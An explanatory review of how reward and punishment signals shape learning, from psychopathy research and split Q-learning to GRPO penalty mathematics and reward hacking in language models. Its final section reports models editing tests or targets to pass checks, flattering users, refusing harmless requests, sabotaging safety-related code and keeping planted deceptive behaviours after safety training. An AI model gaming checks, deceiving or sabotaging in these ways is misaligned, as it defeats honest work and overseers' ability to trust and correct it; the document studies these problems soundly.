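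Lin and colleagues chose settings to imitate conditions such as addiction, Parkinson's disease and chronic pain. They tested the agents on simulated gambles, on data from human gambling tasks and on the video game Pac-Man, including versions in which the rewards changed over time. They report that the split learners consistently did better than standard Q-learning and two related methods. This is encouraging for learning under changing rewards, but the scores don't measure how long an agent kept up a behaviour after it began to bring penalties. The researchers also picked gambles with particular payoff patterns and included several split variants, which gave the approach more chances to outperform the other methods.

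MaxPain, an algorithm by Elfwing and Seymour (2017) in *Parallel reward and punishment control in humans and robots*, differs in how it looks ahead. One stream predicts the best reward available later and the other predicts the worst pain. Suppose a walkway leads to a spot where one step hurts by 10 points and another is harmless. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the harmless step, so the walkway seems perfectly safe. MaxPain's pain stream assumes the harmful one and, with a discount of 0.9, gives the walkway a pain value of 9. The agent then combines the two:

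score = w × predicted reward − (1 − w) × predicted pain

Elfwing and Seymour tested MaxPain in a grid world and in a version of the mountain car problem, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The agents explored more effectively early in training and behaved more safely. However, an agent this cautious may avoid a walkway it could cross without harm.

The button task has no later steps to consider, so whether the agent persists depends only on the mixing weight, w. Unless the algorithm rescales the predictions, the agent persists when w is above two thirds. Elfwing and Seymour studied learning a task safely from the start, so their results do not show how MaxPain agents respond to a penalty introduced after the behaviour is established.

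Neither algorithm has a conflict system. Both combine reward and punishment into one score before choosing, so an option worth +10 and −10 again gets the same score as one worth nothing. The agent still stores the information that Fua and colleagues wanted to keep, and a designer could use it to trigger a pause, though neither algorithm does so.

### An argument from psychopathy to AI

In December 2022 Cameron Berg published *Computational signatures of psychopathy* on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. Part of the essay is about a failure to automatically take other people's perspectives. The rest is about punishment, and its argument is roughly as follows.

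1. People with psychopathy learn normally from reward but poorly from punishment.
2. The brain handles approach and avoidance with largely separate systems.
3. Evolution produced this separation because brains have to solve many unpredictable problems, so artificial agents that learn many goals over a lifetime will probably develop it too.
4. Such agents may not learn avoidance well by default.

Berg concludes that developers should watch for this asymmetry and make sure their agents learn robustly from both reward and punishment. Otherwise an agent might resemble a child who is rejected for hitting other children but never learns that hitting them is a bad idea.

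The evidence for poor learning from punishment comes from Blair's number game. Berg's description of it as well replicated is too strong, because De Brito and colleagues' repeat of the task was inconclusive and groups overlapped heavily on related tasks. The evidence better supports a moderate weakness in some settings than a general inability to learn from punishment.

That weakness may also lie in memory. PsyPost's *People with psychopathic traits fail to learn from painful outcomes* reports an experiment in which people with stronger psychopathic traits quickly returned to their initial beliefs after experiencing pain. If the button-presser had a learning rate of 0.2 but drifted a quarter of the way back to its old estimate of +1 before each new choice, its estimate would settle at +0.25, so it would still prefer to press even though it reacted to every penalty. More penalties of the same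 size wouldn't help, but a reminder just before each choice might.

Brains probably have partly separate systems for approach and avoidance, but Berg relies on the older version of Gray's theory, in which the inhibition system responds to punishment. In the revised version, failing to learn from a penalty could come from weak avoidance or from weak conflict detection. The essay also cites loss aversion as a sign of separate processing, but this is weak support because a single system that weights losses twice as much as gains would also be loss-averse.

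The prediction that artificial agents will develop the same division is the least certain step. Split Q-learning and MaxPain have two streams because their designers built them in, so they can show that separation is useful but not that it emerges on its own. There is no obvious reason for an agent that receives only the total of reward and penalty to learn to represent them separately. It might do so if rewards and dangers came from different sources that changed independently, because it could then update one estimate and keep the other. Researchers could test this by training networks in such environments and checking whether separate representations appear.

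Berg gives three reasons why agents might not learn avoidance well. Developers might hesitate to punish systems that could be sentient, avoidance could be technically harder to learn, and it is easier to specify what an agent should do than everything it should not do. The third reason is the most convincing, but it describes a gap in the reward function. An agent that receives no penalty for a harmful act behaves like one that gives the penalty zero weight, even if it would learn well from a penalty.

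The main reply in the essay's comments objects to words like "deficit" and "impaired". Someone who dislikes scary films doesn't have a deficit in enjoying them, and people with psychopathy may likewise find most things less unpleasant than others do. On this view, a child who doesn't mind being rejected hasn't failed to learn from punishment, because rejection was barely a punishment for that child. The commenter adds that players in Blair's game may have cared about more than points, and that some may have enjoyed pressing the key to see what happened.

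In the terms used here, the reply proposes a low weight on penalties rather than a low learning rate. This explanation doesn't fit Blair's original results perfectly. The normal performance on winning numbers counts against a general liking for pressing, and the lack of response to the size of losses counts against a low weight on penalties.

For an artificial agent, a developer can often settle this dispute by reading the code. An agent with a penalty coefficient set to 0.25 is optimising correctly for what its designer specified. It may still do harm, so developers should check that penalties change what an agent does. This practical part of Berg's conclusion does not depend on any comparison to psychopathy.

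However, an agent that learns well from penalties could still behave psychopathically. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) made a language model much more exploitative and callous by amplifying features inside the network, without changing how it learned from punishment. An agent that is penalised only when caught could also learn to avoid being caught.

### What a single reward signal leaves out

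Most reinforcement learning gives the agent a single number for each outcome. The table compares the parts of the revised theory with a policy trained on that number using policy gradients.

| Part of the theory | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity to gains and losses | The sizes that the designer gives to rewards and penalties before adding them up |
| Approach system | Updates that make an action more likely when it did better than the baseline |
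| Avoidance system | Updates that make an action less likely when it did worse than the baseline |
| A missing reward repels and a missing penalty attracts | The same updates, since the baseline includes what the agent expected |
| Conflict system | None built in |
| Fear as distinct from anxiety | None |

Positive and negative updates correspond only partly to approach and avoidance. Both change the same network, and the sign of an update depends on whether the outcome was above or below the baseline, not on whether it was a reward or a penalty. A designer can create something like weak avoidance by shrinking every negative update, but that agent would also learn less from rewards that fall below the baseline.

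Random exploration is a poor substitute for a conflict system because it makes an agent try other actions no more often when an option is both attractive and dangerous than when nothing is at stake.

An agent can still learn to check for a penalty before acting if checking increases its average reward. Suppose the button-presser can give up 0.1 points to find out whether the 2-point penalty is active before deciding whether to press. If the penalty is active on 30% of trials, pressing without checking earns 0.4 points on average, while checking first earns 0.6. The agent should learn to check whenever the penalty is active on more than 10% of trials and fewer than 90%. But if the penalty was never active during training, checking only loses the agent 0.1 points, so it will have learned not to check by the time the penalty is introduced.

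## Positive and negative signals in training language models

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on questions that a program can mark, such as maths problems with known solutions or coding tasks with tests. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. In the simplest version, a right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1. Developers used this method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

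A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from many thousands of options. The reward arrives only after the last token, and every token in the answer gets the same reward. If a solution goes wrong in its last line, the penalty also applies to the correct steps before it. Much of this effect cancels out over many samples, because the same correct steps also appear in right answers.

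### What one penalty does to a token

The network gives every possible next token its own logit. With this many options, the softmax rule becomes:

probability of a token = exp(its logit) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The policy gradient moves the logits in the direction that raises the logarithm of the sampled token's probability, and multiplies the move by the reward. If the sampled token has probability p, the slope of that logarithm is 1 − p for its own logit. For the logit of another token with probability q, the slope is −q. A reward of −1 reverses both signs, so with a step size of a:

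change in the sampled token's logit = −a × (1 − p)

change in another token's logit = +a × q

Suppose a model assigns the next token probabilities of 60% for "12", 30% for "15" and 10% for "9", and the right answer is 15. The model samples "12" and receives −1. With a step size of 1, which is far too large for real training but makes the effect visible, the three logits change by −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1, and the probabilities become 44%, 44% and 12%. If the model had instead sampled "15" and received +1, that token would have risen to 59% and both others would have fallen. A reward therefore raises the sampled token and lowers all the others, while a penalty moves probability mainly to the most likely alternative, whether or not it is correct.

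The factor 1 − p makes a penalty weak when the model is confident in the penalised token. A penalty lowers the logit of a token with 95% probability by 0.05 times the step size, and that of a token with 5% probability by 0.95 times the step size, which is 19 times as much. If there are only two possible tokens and the step size is 0.1, a single penalty reduces the likely token's probability from 95% to 94.95%, or the unlikely token's from 5% to 4.2%.

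The model also produces the likely token 19 times as often, so if every appearance is penalised, both logits fall at the same average rate, p(1 − p) times the step size, as given earlier for saturated policies. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) give p(1 − p) as the change from a single sample, because they differentiate the probability instead of its logarithm. But their training losses contain the ratio of the new probability to the old one. At the start of an update, that ratio has the same slope as the logarithm, so the 19-fold difference per sample applies to those losses too.

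Penalties have little effect on tokens that the model predicts with high confidence. Zhu and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because wrong answers contain plenty of correct grammar that a penalty should not erase. However, it also means that penalties do little to weaken a bad habit the model has learned very well.

These formulas treat each logit as if it could move independently. In a real network, the logits depend on shared parameters, so a penalty in one sentence can change the model's choices in others.

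### Marking answers against each other

Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares answers to the same question. The formula, as given in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026), is:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

The update then uses the advantage instead of the raw reward. Suppose two of eight answers are right and earn 1 point each. The table shows the effect of increasing the penalty for a wrong answer.

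| Reward for a wrong answer | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| −1 | −0.50 | 0.87 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| −10 | −7.25 | 4.76 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

The larger penalty increases the distance from the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor, so it has no effect. With only two possible outcomes, the advantages depend on how many answers had each outcome and on which outcome was better. For the button-presser, whose presses earn 1 point, a penalty of 1.01 points would discourage pressing as strongly as a penalty of 100. A penalty of 0.99 would encourage pressing just as strongly. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator, which matters only when the outcomes are almost equal.)

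The other consequence is more serious for an established habit. If all the answers in a group show the penalised behaviour and earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If the model shows the habit in 99% of its answers, the probability that all eight answers in a group show it is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. The table gives this probability for other rates and group sizes.

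| Share of answers with the habit | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

In most of the remaining groups of eight at the 99% rate, exactly one answer lacks the habit. That answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so the model learns mainly from rare exceptions. Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies these exceptions. If the habit is a single yes-or-no choice, like pressing the button, its logit falls by an average of 0.026 times the step size per group. The fall would be 0.0099 times the step size if the algorithm only subtracted the average reward of the other answers and the two outcomes were 1 point apart. Although 92% of the groups produce no update in GRPO, the same groups produce none in methods that only subtract an average, so GRPO is not unusually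 slow to remove a habit.

### When the size of a penalty matters

The size of the penalty matters only when a group contains more than two outcomes. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and a habit such as flattering the user loses either half a point or 2 points. The table shows a group with one of each combination.

| Answer | Reward, small penalty | Advantage | Reward, large penalty | Advantage |
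|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no habit | 1 | +1.34 | 1 | +1.34 |
| Right, with habit | 0.5 | +0.45 | −1 | −0.45 |
| Wrong, no habit | 0 | −0.45 | 0 | +0.45 |
| Wrong, with habit | −0.5 | −1.34 | −2 | −1.34 |

With the small penalty, the algorithm still reinforces right answers that contain flattery. The flattery should decline anyway, because the model can leave it out and still be right. It would persist if only flattering answers were right, since they would earn half a point and answers without flattery would earn nothing. The large penalty would remove the habit even in that case, but it would also lead the algorithm to reinforce wrong answers that don't flatter.

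Training runs combine rewards in this way. In *Residual Advantage* (2026), a right answer earned one point if it was no longer than 8,000 tokens, and the reward then fell gradually to zero at 12,000. The reduction came before the normalisation. Suppose seven answers to an easy question are right and short, while the eighth is right but 10,000 tokens long, so it earns half a point. Because the group has only two reward values, the long answer gets the same negative advantage as a wrong answer would have had in its place.

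The size of a penalty also matters in methods that don't divide by the standard deviation. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe two such methods, RLOO and Dr. GRPO, which only subtract an average. In these methods, doubling the gap between two outcomes doubles the gradient.

Developers can also calculate the advantages first and then multiply those of right and wrong answers by different weights. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tried weights from 0.2 to 5 in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Training depended mainly on the ratio of the two weights, so doubling the weight on right answers had much the same effect as halving the weight on wrong ones. This is probably because their optimiser, AdamW, divides each update by the recent size of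 the gradients, which largely cancels out any factor common to both weights. If a penalty doubles every gradient in RLOO, that doubling could cancel out in the same way.

### Learning from only right or only wrong answers

To separate the two signals, Zhu and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, only on its right answers and another only on its wrong ones. They used 7,500 problems from the MATH collection, with eight answers per problem. They had to switch off the normalisation for both versions, because it would have turned rewards that are all +1 or all −1 into zero. For comparison, they also trained the model with GRPO and with PPO, which both use right and wrong answers.

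They measured success by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 shows whether the model can find a solution in many tries. A last version learned from both right and wrong answers but multiplied the reward for right answers by 0.1. The table gives the results in per cent for the MATH test problems and for AIME 2025, a harder competition.

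| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, rewards multiplied by 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

A model that was never rewarded for right answers therefore became almost as accurate as one trained with GRPO. This can happen because, according to the token formulas, each penalty moves probability to the model's next most likely options, which often include the right one if the model is already good at mathematics.

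Training on right answers alone made the model's answers less varied. With four or more attempts at each MATH problem, it did worse than the untrained model, probably because each reward also lowers the probability of other correct solutions. Its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over different tokens, fell rapidly, whereas training on wrong answers alone kept entropy close to its original level.

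The differences on AIME are less reliable than those on MATH because AIME has only 30 problems. The gap between 53.3% and 56.7% is one problem.

The results were similar for a second model, Qwen3-4B, which can reason at length before it answers. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with that mode switched off. Training on wrong answers alone raised its accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it achieved with the mode switched on. GRPO reached 93.9%, and training on right answers alone did not improve accuracy.

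These experiments measure accuracy and diversity. They don't test whether an established habit survives a penalty, because the model was not rewarded for its wrong answers, either earlier in training or at the same time as the penalty. The experiments by Tang, Heckel and others described below have the same limit. They can show how strongly training responds to each signal, but not how long a previously rewarded behaviour would last.

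If the developers dropped all penalties, a behaviour that still earned its reward would grow stronger. Wrong answers would still become less likely, because every reward for a right answer lowers their probability. Similarly, an agent that ignores losses still switches after a reversal.

### How far the results generalise

Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably when they trained on wrong answers alone for hundreds of steps. The version with a small weight on right answers did not have this problem. They also used only Qwen models. This matters because Heckel and colleagues cite research in which Qwen models improved on MATH even when the rewards were random or incorrect. Some of the improvement from penalties could therefore come from almost any training signal.

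Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three models for 300 steps each. The combined method was DAPO, a refinement of GRPO.

| Model | Right answers only | Wrong answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Some improvement | Some improvement | Most improvement |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Guessed answers without working them out | Produced garbled text | Improved |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Got worse | Got worse | Improved |

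All three models are related to Qwen, but only the mathematics model clearly benefited from training on wrong answers alone. Qwen3-8B-Base produced garbled text, which can happen when a model is trained without rewards. Each penalty makes the tokens the model has just used less likely and others more likely, including irrelevant ones, and repeated penalties eventually make nonsense likely enough to appear.

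A moderate emphasis on penalties still helped. The mathematics model had its best validation results when right answers had half the weight of wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues' version, with a weight of 0.1 on right answers, also averaged about a point more than DAPO on each of the three models. These averages are somewhat inflated because Tang and colleagues reported each run's best checkpoint, chosen by its scores on the same five tests.

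The paper's method doubles the penalty on the most probable fifth of tokens in wrong answers and the reward on the least probable fifth in right answers. Both multipliers then fall from 2 to 1 over 200 steps. The doubled penalty partly offsets the protection of confident tokens, but an ordinary penalty still moves a token with probability 0.05 9.5 times as far as a doubled penalty moves one with probability 0.95. The method raised the average on the three models by 3 to 5 points over DAPO.

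Heckel and colleagues studied questions that the model almost always gets wrong. One of their methods, Linear-R, gives each wrong answer an advantage of −1, even when every answer in the group is wrong, and gives right answers a larger advantage the rarer they are. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to combine given numbers into a target number, starting from an accuracy of about 2.5%. GRPO and RLOO levelled off at around 74%, while Linear-R reached about 80% in each of three runs. In a related method, removing the signal from all-wrong groups made training less stable and the final result worse.

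Linear-R made no meaningful difference for two models that started with an accuracy of 30% to 40%. It also needed an adjustment for a Llama model that got only 1.3% of its problems right at first. Almost every group of answers was entirely wrong, so penalties would have dominated, and Heckel and colleagues ignored those groups for the first 50 or 100 steps.

Linear-R would be a natural choice against a habit that appears in nearly every answer, but groups in which every answer shows the habit would contribute little. At a rate of 99% and with eight answers per group, Linear-R would lower the habit's logit by an average of 0.076 times the step size, about three times as much as GRPO. Only 0.009 of this would come from the all-habit groups, because each penalty in them is still multiplied by 1 − p. The rest would come from groups with at least one answer that lacks the habit.

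Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, made the opposite choice about groups that fail completely. They studied tasks where a check can prove an answer wrong but can't prove it right. For instance, a program can pass a few tests and still have a bug. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, about a fifth of the programs by Qwen3-4B that passed the public tests were wrong. On a set of logic puzzles, 73% of the answers that passed the checks were wrong. GRPO would reinforce all of these wrong answers.

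Their method, NOPO, learns only from failures. It multiplies each penalty by the share of the group that passed, so a group with no passes has no effect. The penalty also weakens once an answer becomes less likely than it was under the original model. The table shows the percentage of CodeContests problems that Qwen3-4B solved.

| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
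| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| Both, with less weight on passes | 22.4 | 47.6 | 63.6 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

NOPO solved many more problems than GRPO over 512 attempts, but GRPO was much better for a user who wants a single answer. Simpler methods that learned only from failures did worse than NOPO.

Linear-R and NOPO probably treat all-failed groups differently because of how the rest of each method works. Linear-R also rewards right answers, which gives the model some guidance about where to move probability. Xu and colleagues have no such signal in NOPO, and point out that a penalty specifies what to avoid but not what to do instead. The drawback of their caution is that NOPO would do nothing about a habit that appeared in every answer.

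### Penalties on old data

Penalties are most likely to destabilise training when the answers come from an older version of the model. Generating answers is slow, so developers often generate a large batch and use it for several updates. By the later updates, the model differs from the version that generated the answers.

When a model trains on fresh answers, a penalised token becomes rarer, so it is sampled and penalised less often. In stored data, the token keeps appearing however unlikely it has become. Each penalty also grows, because the factor 1 − p approaches 1 as the token's probability p approaches zero. If an algorithm penalises a stored token a hundred times, starting from a probability of 5% and using a step size of 0.1, the token's logit falls by almost 10. This divides its odds by more than 20,000, even before the other logits rise.

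The effect of a reward is limited because a token's probability can't exceed 1, but penalties can keep lowering a token's logit indefinitely. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) makes this argument for the simplest algorithm with rewards of +1 and −1, and concludes that the model's output eventually degenerates without safeguards. The usual safeguards are to stop early, subtract a baseline or keep the model close to the old policy. According to the paper, they all work by fully or partly ignoring the wrong answers.

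Wrong answers can also dominate training through quantity alone. In *BAPO* (2025), they outnumbered right answers early in training. They also contained more tokens, because the model wrote longer answers to difficult questions. The paper proposes balancing the contributions of tokens from right and wrong answers.

PPO and GRPO use clipping to keep training stable. A penalty typically stops having an effect once the token's probability has fallen more than 20% below its value when the model wrote the answer, and a reward stops having an effect once the probability has risen more than 20% above that value. Clipping can also slow the loss of a habit. If the alternative to the habit starts at a probability of 1%, rewards can raise it only to about 1.2% on the first batch. At that pace it takes 22 batches to pass 50%, though penalties on the habit itself may speed this up a little. DAPO allows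 larger increases, partly so that such unlikely tokens can gain probability faster.

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) tested how much old data GRPO can tolerate in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* They used each batch for 1,024 updates, while developers commonly use about four. With normal clipping, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving at a lower accuracy, because the algorithm discarded more and more of the data. When they let a token's probability fall without limit or rise to five times its old value, the model learned quickly at first and then collapsed. Just before the collapse, the tokens in below-average answers had become far less likely than when the model wrote them.

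Surprisingly, the main cause was the tokens that came after these very unlikely ones. The unlikely tokens themselves barely affect training, because GRPO multiplies each update by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. But if a stored answer begins with "Let us guess" and the model no longer starts solutions that way, GRPO still penalises the rest of the answer at nearly full strength, although the model would now hardly ever reach those words. Training still collapsed when Tian and colleagues removed only the unlikely tokens, but became stable when they removed the later ones.

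Their final method discards a whole below-average answer once one of its tokens becomes 10,000 times less likely than when the model wrote it. With this rule and four large batches, training took about two thirds of the usual time on average, and four of five models were at least as accurate as with standard GRPO.

Training on fresh data still carries some risk, because developers usually generate answers with one program and train with another, and the two can give slightly different probabilities for the same token. Tang and colleagues found that training on wrong answers widened this gap, and that giving those answers more weight widened it further. Because large gaps can make training collapse, their method doubles the penalty on confident tokens only at first.

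## Whether penalties remove behaviour that language models were rewarded for

Language models sometimes earn rewards in ways their developers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. A model told to fix a program may edit the tests so that they pass, and a model scored on how much people like its answers may flatter them. Developers can withdraw the reward, which resembles extinction in animal experiments, or penalise the behaviour. Either can reduce the behaviour considerably. When it persists, the cause is often the design of the training rather than how the model weighs reward against penalty.

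### Retraining a model that already has the habit

Chatbots commonly learn through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second network, the reward model, learns people's preferences and scores each answer. The chatbot can exploit any quirk in these scores. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of Llama-2-7B that had learned in this way to refuse harmless requests or to write needlessly long answers.

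The researchers compared answers from before and after RLHF to reconstruct what the training had rewarded. They split this reward into components and used known examples of each habit to find the components responsible. They then trained the models further, with one version leaving these components out of the reward and another subtracting them so that the habit lowered the reward.

| Measure | Before retraining | Reward for the habit withdrawn | Habit penalised |
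|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 23.4% | 10.8% | 8.2% |
| Harmful requests refused | 89.8% | 90.8% | 91.2% |
| Answers both longer and worse than an alternative | 42% | 21% | 16% |

Withdrawing the reward did most of the work. It removed 12.6 percentage points of needless refusals, and the penalty removed only 2.6 more.

This is a little surprising, because the retraining also charged the model for moving away from its old behaviour. Developers often add such a charge, called a KL penalty, to stop a model from drifting into nonsense. Here, however, the old behaviour included the habit. If training reaches its optimum, the odds of the habit are

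new odds = old odds × exp(reward difference / strength of the charge)

where the reward difference is the reward for the habit minus the reward for its alternative. If the two earn the same, the odds don't change at all. The rest of the reward must therefore have favoured answering harmless requests, and withdrawal worked because something else paid better.

The charge acts like a choice trace that never fades. Suppose the button-presser presses on 99% of trials, and pressing is now 1 point worse than waiting. The optimal policy presses on less than 1% of trials if the charge has a strength of 0.1, but on 93% if the strength is 0.5, however long training continues. At any strength above about 0.22, the optimal policy still presses on more than 50% of trials, even though the agent counts the penalty in full.

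Beigi and colleagues come closest to following a rewarded behaviour into a penalty phase, but they did not compare penalties of different sizes, report how many steps the behaviour took to decline, or test whether it returned. Subtracting the responsible components also replaced the reward with a penalty, as in Luo's sign reversal, so the behaviour no longer earned reward.

### Penalising a shortcut that still pays

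In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) kept the reward fixed and varied the penalty. The models had to combine given numbers into a target number by editing a small program. Passing a test earned 1 point, but the models could also edit the test or change the target.

Qwen2.5-7B did not learn to cheat from this reward alone. The researchers then trained it to imitate about 15,600 worked solutions by another model, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. When they trained it on the reward again, it began cheating within 100 steps. In the final evaluation, it cheated in 96% of its answers when it always picked the most likely token, and in 85% when it sampled normally.

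The penalised versions received 1 point for an honest solution, 0 for a failed test, and either 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 for successful cheating. All three penalties brought cheating below 20%, and larger penalties reduced it more. The models also kept improving at the puzzles, whereas a strict instruction not to cheat reduced honest solutions to zero.

The penalty was in place from the start of reinforcement learning, when the model still rarely cheated. The experiment shows that a penalty can keep a behaviour from becoming common, which may be much easier than removing one that already appears in 96% of answers.

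The sizes of the penalties mattered because an answer could be an honest solution, a successful cheat or a failure. Khalifa and colleagues used GRPO with eight answers per problem. The table shows a made-up group of four honest solutions, one successful cheat and three failures, and omits the small part of the reward that depended on formatting.

| Answer | Reward, penalty of 0.25 | Advantage | Reward, penalty of 0.75 | Advantage |
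|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and right | 1 | +0.87 | 1 | +0.99 |
| Cheating | 0.75 | +0.33 | 0.25 | −0.59 |
| Honest but wrong | 0 | −1.27 | 0 | −1.12 |

With the smaller penalty, training still reinforces cheating. On a problem that the model can't solve honestly, even the larger penalty has no effect. If one answer cheats and the other seven fail, the cheating answer gets an advantage of +2.65 whether it earns 1 point or 0.25. The reward outweighs the penalty because of how the answers are scored, so even a model that weighs every point correctly will learn to cheat on hard problems.

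Developers sometimes give a detected cheat no reward. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a second model inspected solutions that passed the tests, and those it classified as successful hacks received zero. A detected cheat therefore earns the same as an honest failure. Suppose the inspector catches 90% of cheats on a task the model being trained can't solve, and an undetected cheat earns 1 point. Cheating then earns 0.1 points on average and honest failure earns nothing, so training still favours cheating. If each detected cheat lost 0.25 points, the average for cheating would be −0.125.

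Another approach is to remove the opportunity to cheat. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's developers noticed a tendency towards reward hacking in early experiments. They added training examples of better conduct and had an agent search the training environments for exploits. They kept closing the loopholes until the agent found no more. This should prevent further rewards for cheating, but it doesn't show what a model with an established habit would do if it met a new loophole.

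Penalties can also be added while a reward continues. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a language model read answers during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to reward. Such habits spread to most answers in counselling and creative writing when there were no penalties. Adding penalties allowed training to continue for longer before quality declined. This resembles the button task, since the reward model can keep rewarding a habit after the penalty begins. But the penalties probably begin while most habits are still spreading.

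### Too few alternatives to learn from

A penalty can outweigh the reward and still have little effect if the model almost never produces anything but the penalised behaviour, because GRPO provides no learning signal when all the answers in a group get the same score. Rewarding the behaviour contributes to this problem. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the loss of variety during training mainly to tokens with positive advantages. A long period of reward could therefore make a behaviour harder to remove with penalties later, even if the model does not weight reward more heavily than punishment.

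One remedy is to construct groups in which the rewards are bound to differ. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) does this for flattery. Its training data pair each question with different kinds of social pressure and with evidence for opposite conclusions, so a model that always agrees with the user will be right in some cases and wrong in others. Each form of flattery has its own penalty. The model first practises answering without pressure.

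The alternative also has to succeed often enough. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), language models bet on whether a key or a hammer would work. The key was the usual tool, and the rule changed 5% of the time. After two failures of the key, the 18 models put an average of 56% of their bet on the hammer, close to the true probability of 57%. Reinforcement learning raised this share to 77%, which earns more because the hammer is the better bet at that point. After one failure, when the key is still the better bet, training lowered the hammer's share from 22% to 10%.

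In one run, a model never tried the hammer under one of the rules, yet its probability of switching to it under that rule rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned from other problems to switch when the usual tool failed. A model might therefore drop a habit in a situation where it has never tried the alternative. But this depends on the alternative succeeding in other situations, and the same model could learn to switch with one group size and fail to with another.

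### Situations the penalty does not reach

Developers can penalise a habit only in the situations they train on, but the habit may have spread beyond them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. While training ChatGPT to adopt an optional "Nerdy" personality, the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about goblins and other creatures. The word "goblin" appeared 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality later accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common there as in other responses.

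During training, the reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without that personality. OpenAI suspects that the habit spread when developers reused the model's own answers as examples to imitate. The training data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins, and the word became more common again in that model even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

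It is unclear whether this habit outlasted its reward. OpenAI retired the personality in March, and mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 because users could no longer select the setting where they were most common. The model may not have unlearned anything. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. The company has since withdrawn the reward, filtered the training data, and added an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding tool, but it describes no penalty.

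A more serious case comes from Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. According to Khalifa and colleagues' summary, these models also cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code in unrelated settings. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report that the model still misbehaved after later RLHF, but only in some contexts.

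Dubiński and colleagues produced the same pattern using imitation instead of reward. They first trained GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They then trained it on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. Harmful answers almost disappeared on the usual test questions, but the rate was ten times higher, at 0.41%, when the researchers asked for answers formatted as code. They tested eight questions, with 100 answers to each from each of three training runs, so the comparison is probably between ten harmful answers and one, and the size of the difference is uncertain.

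Mixing the two kinds of data made the gap much wider. A model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversations gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time on the usual questions, but 25% of the time with the coding format. A developer who tested only the usual questions would have concluded that the problem was gone.

In 2024, Denison and colleagues investigated whether flattery could lead to reward tampering, in which a model interferes with its own reward. The same year, Hubinger and colleagues planted deceptive behaviours that later safety training failed to remove. The models learned these planted behaviours by imitation, so their survival does not show how long a rewarded behaviour would last.

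### Learning a narrower rule than intended

Even a penalty that covers every relevant situation does not determine what the model learns. A model penalised for editing a test might learn not to cheat, or it might learn only not to edit that file.

In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, models settled on specific ways of cheating. Almost every cheat by Qwen2.5-7B changed the test, while every cheat by the smaller Qwen2.5-3B changed only the target number. A penalty just for editing the test would therefore have covered none of the smaller model's cheating. The penalty in the experiment covered both methods.

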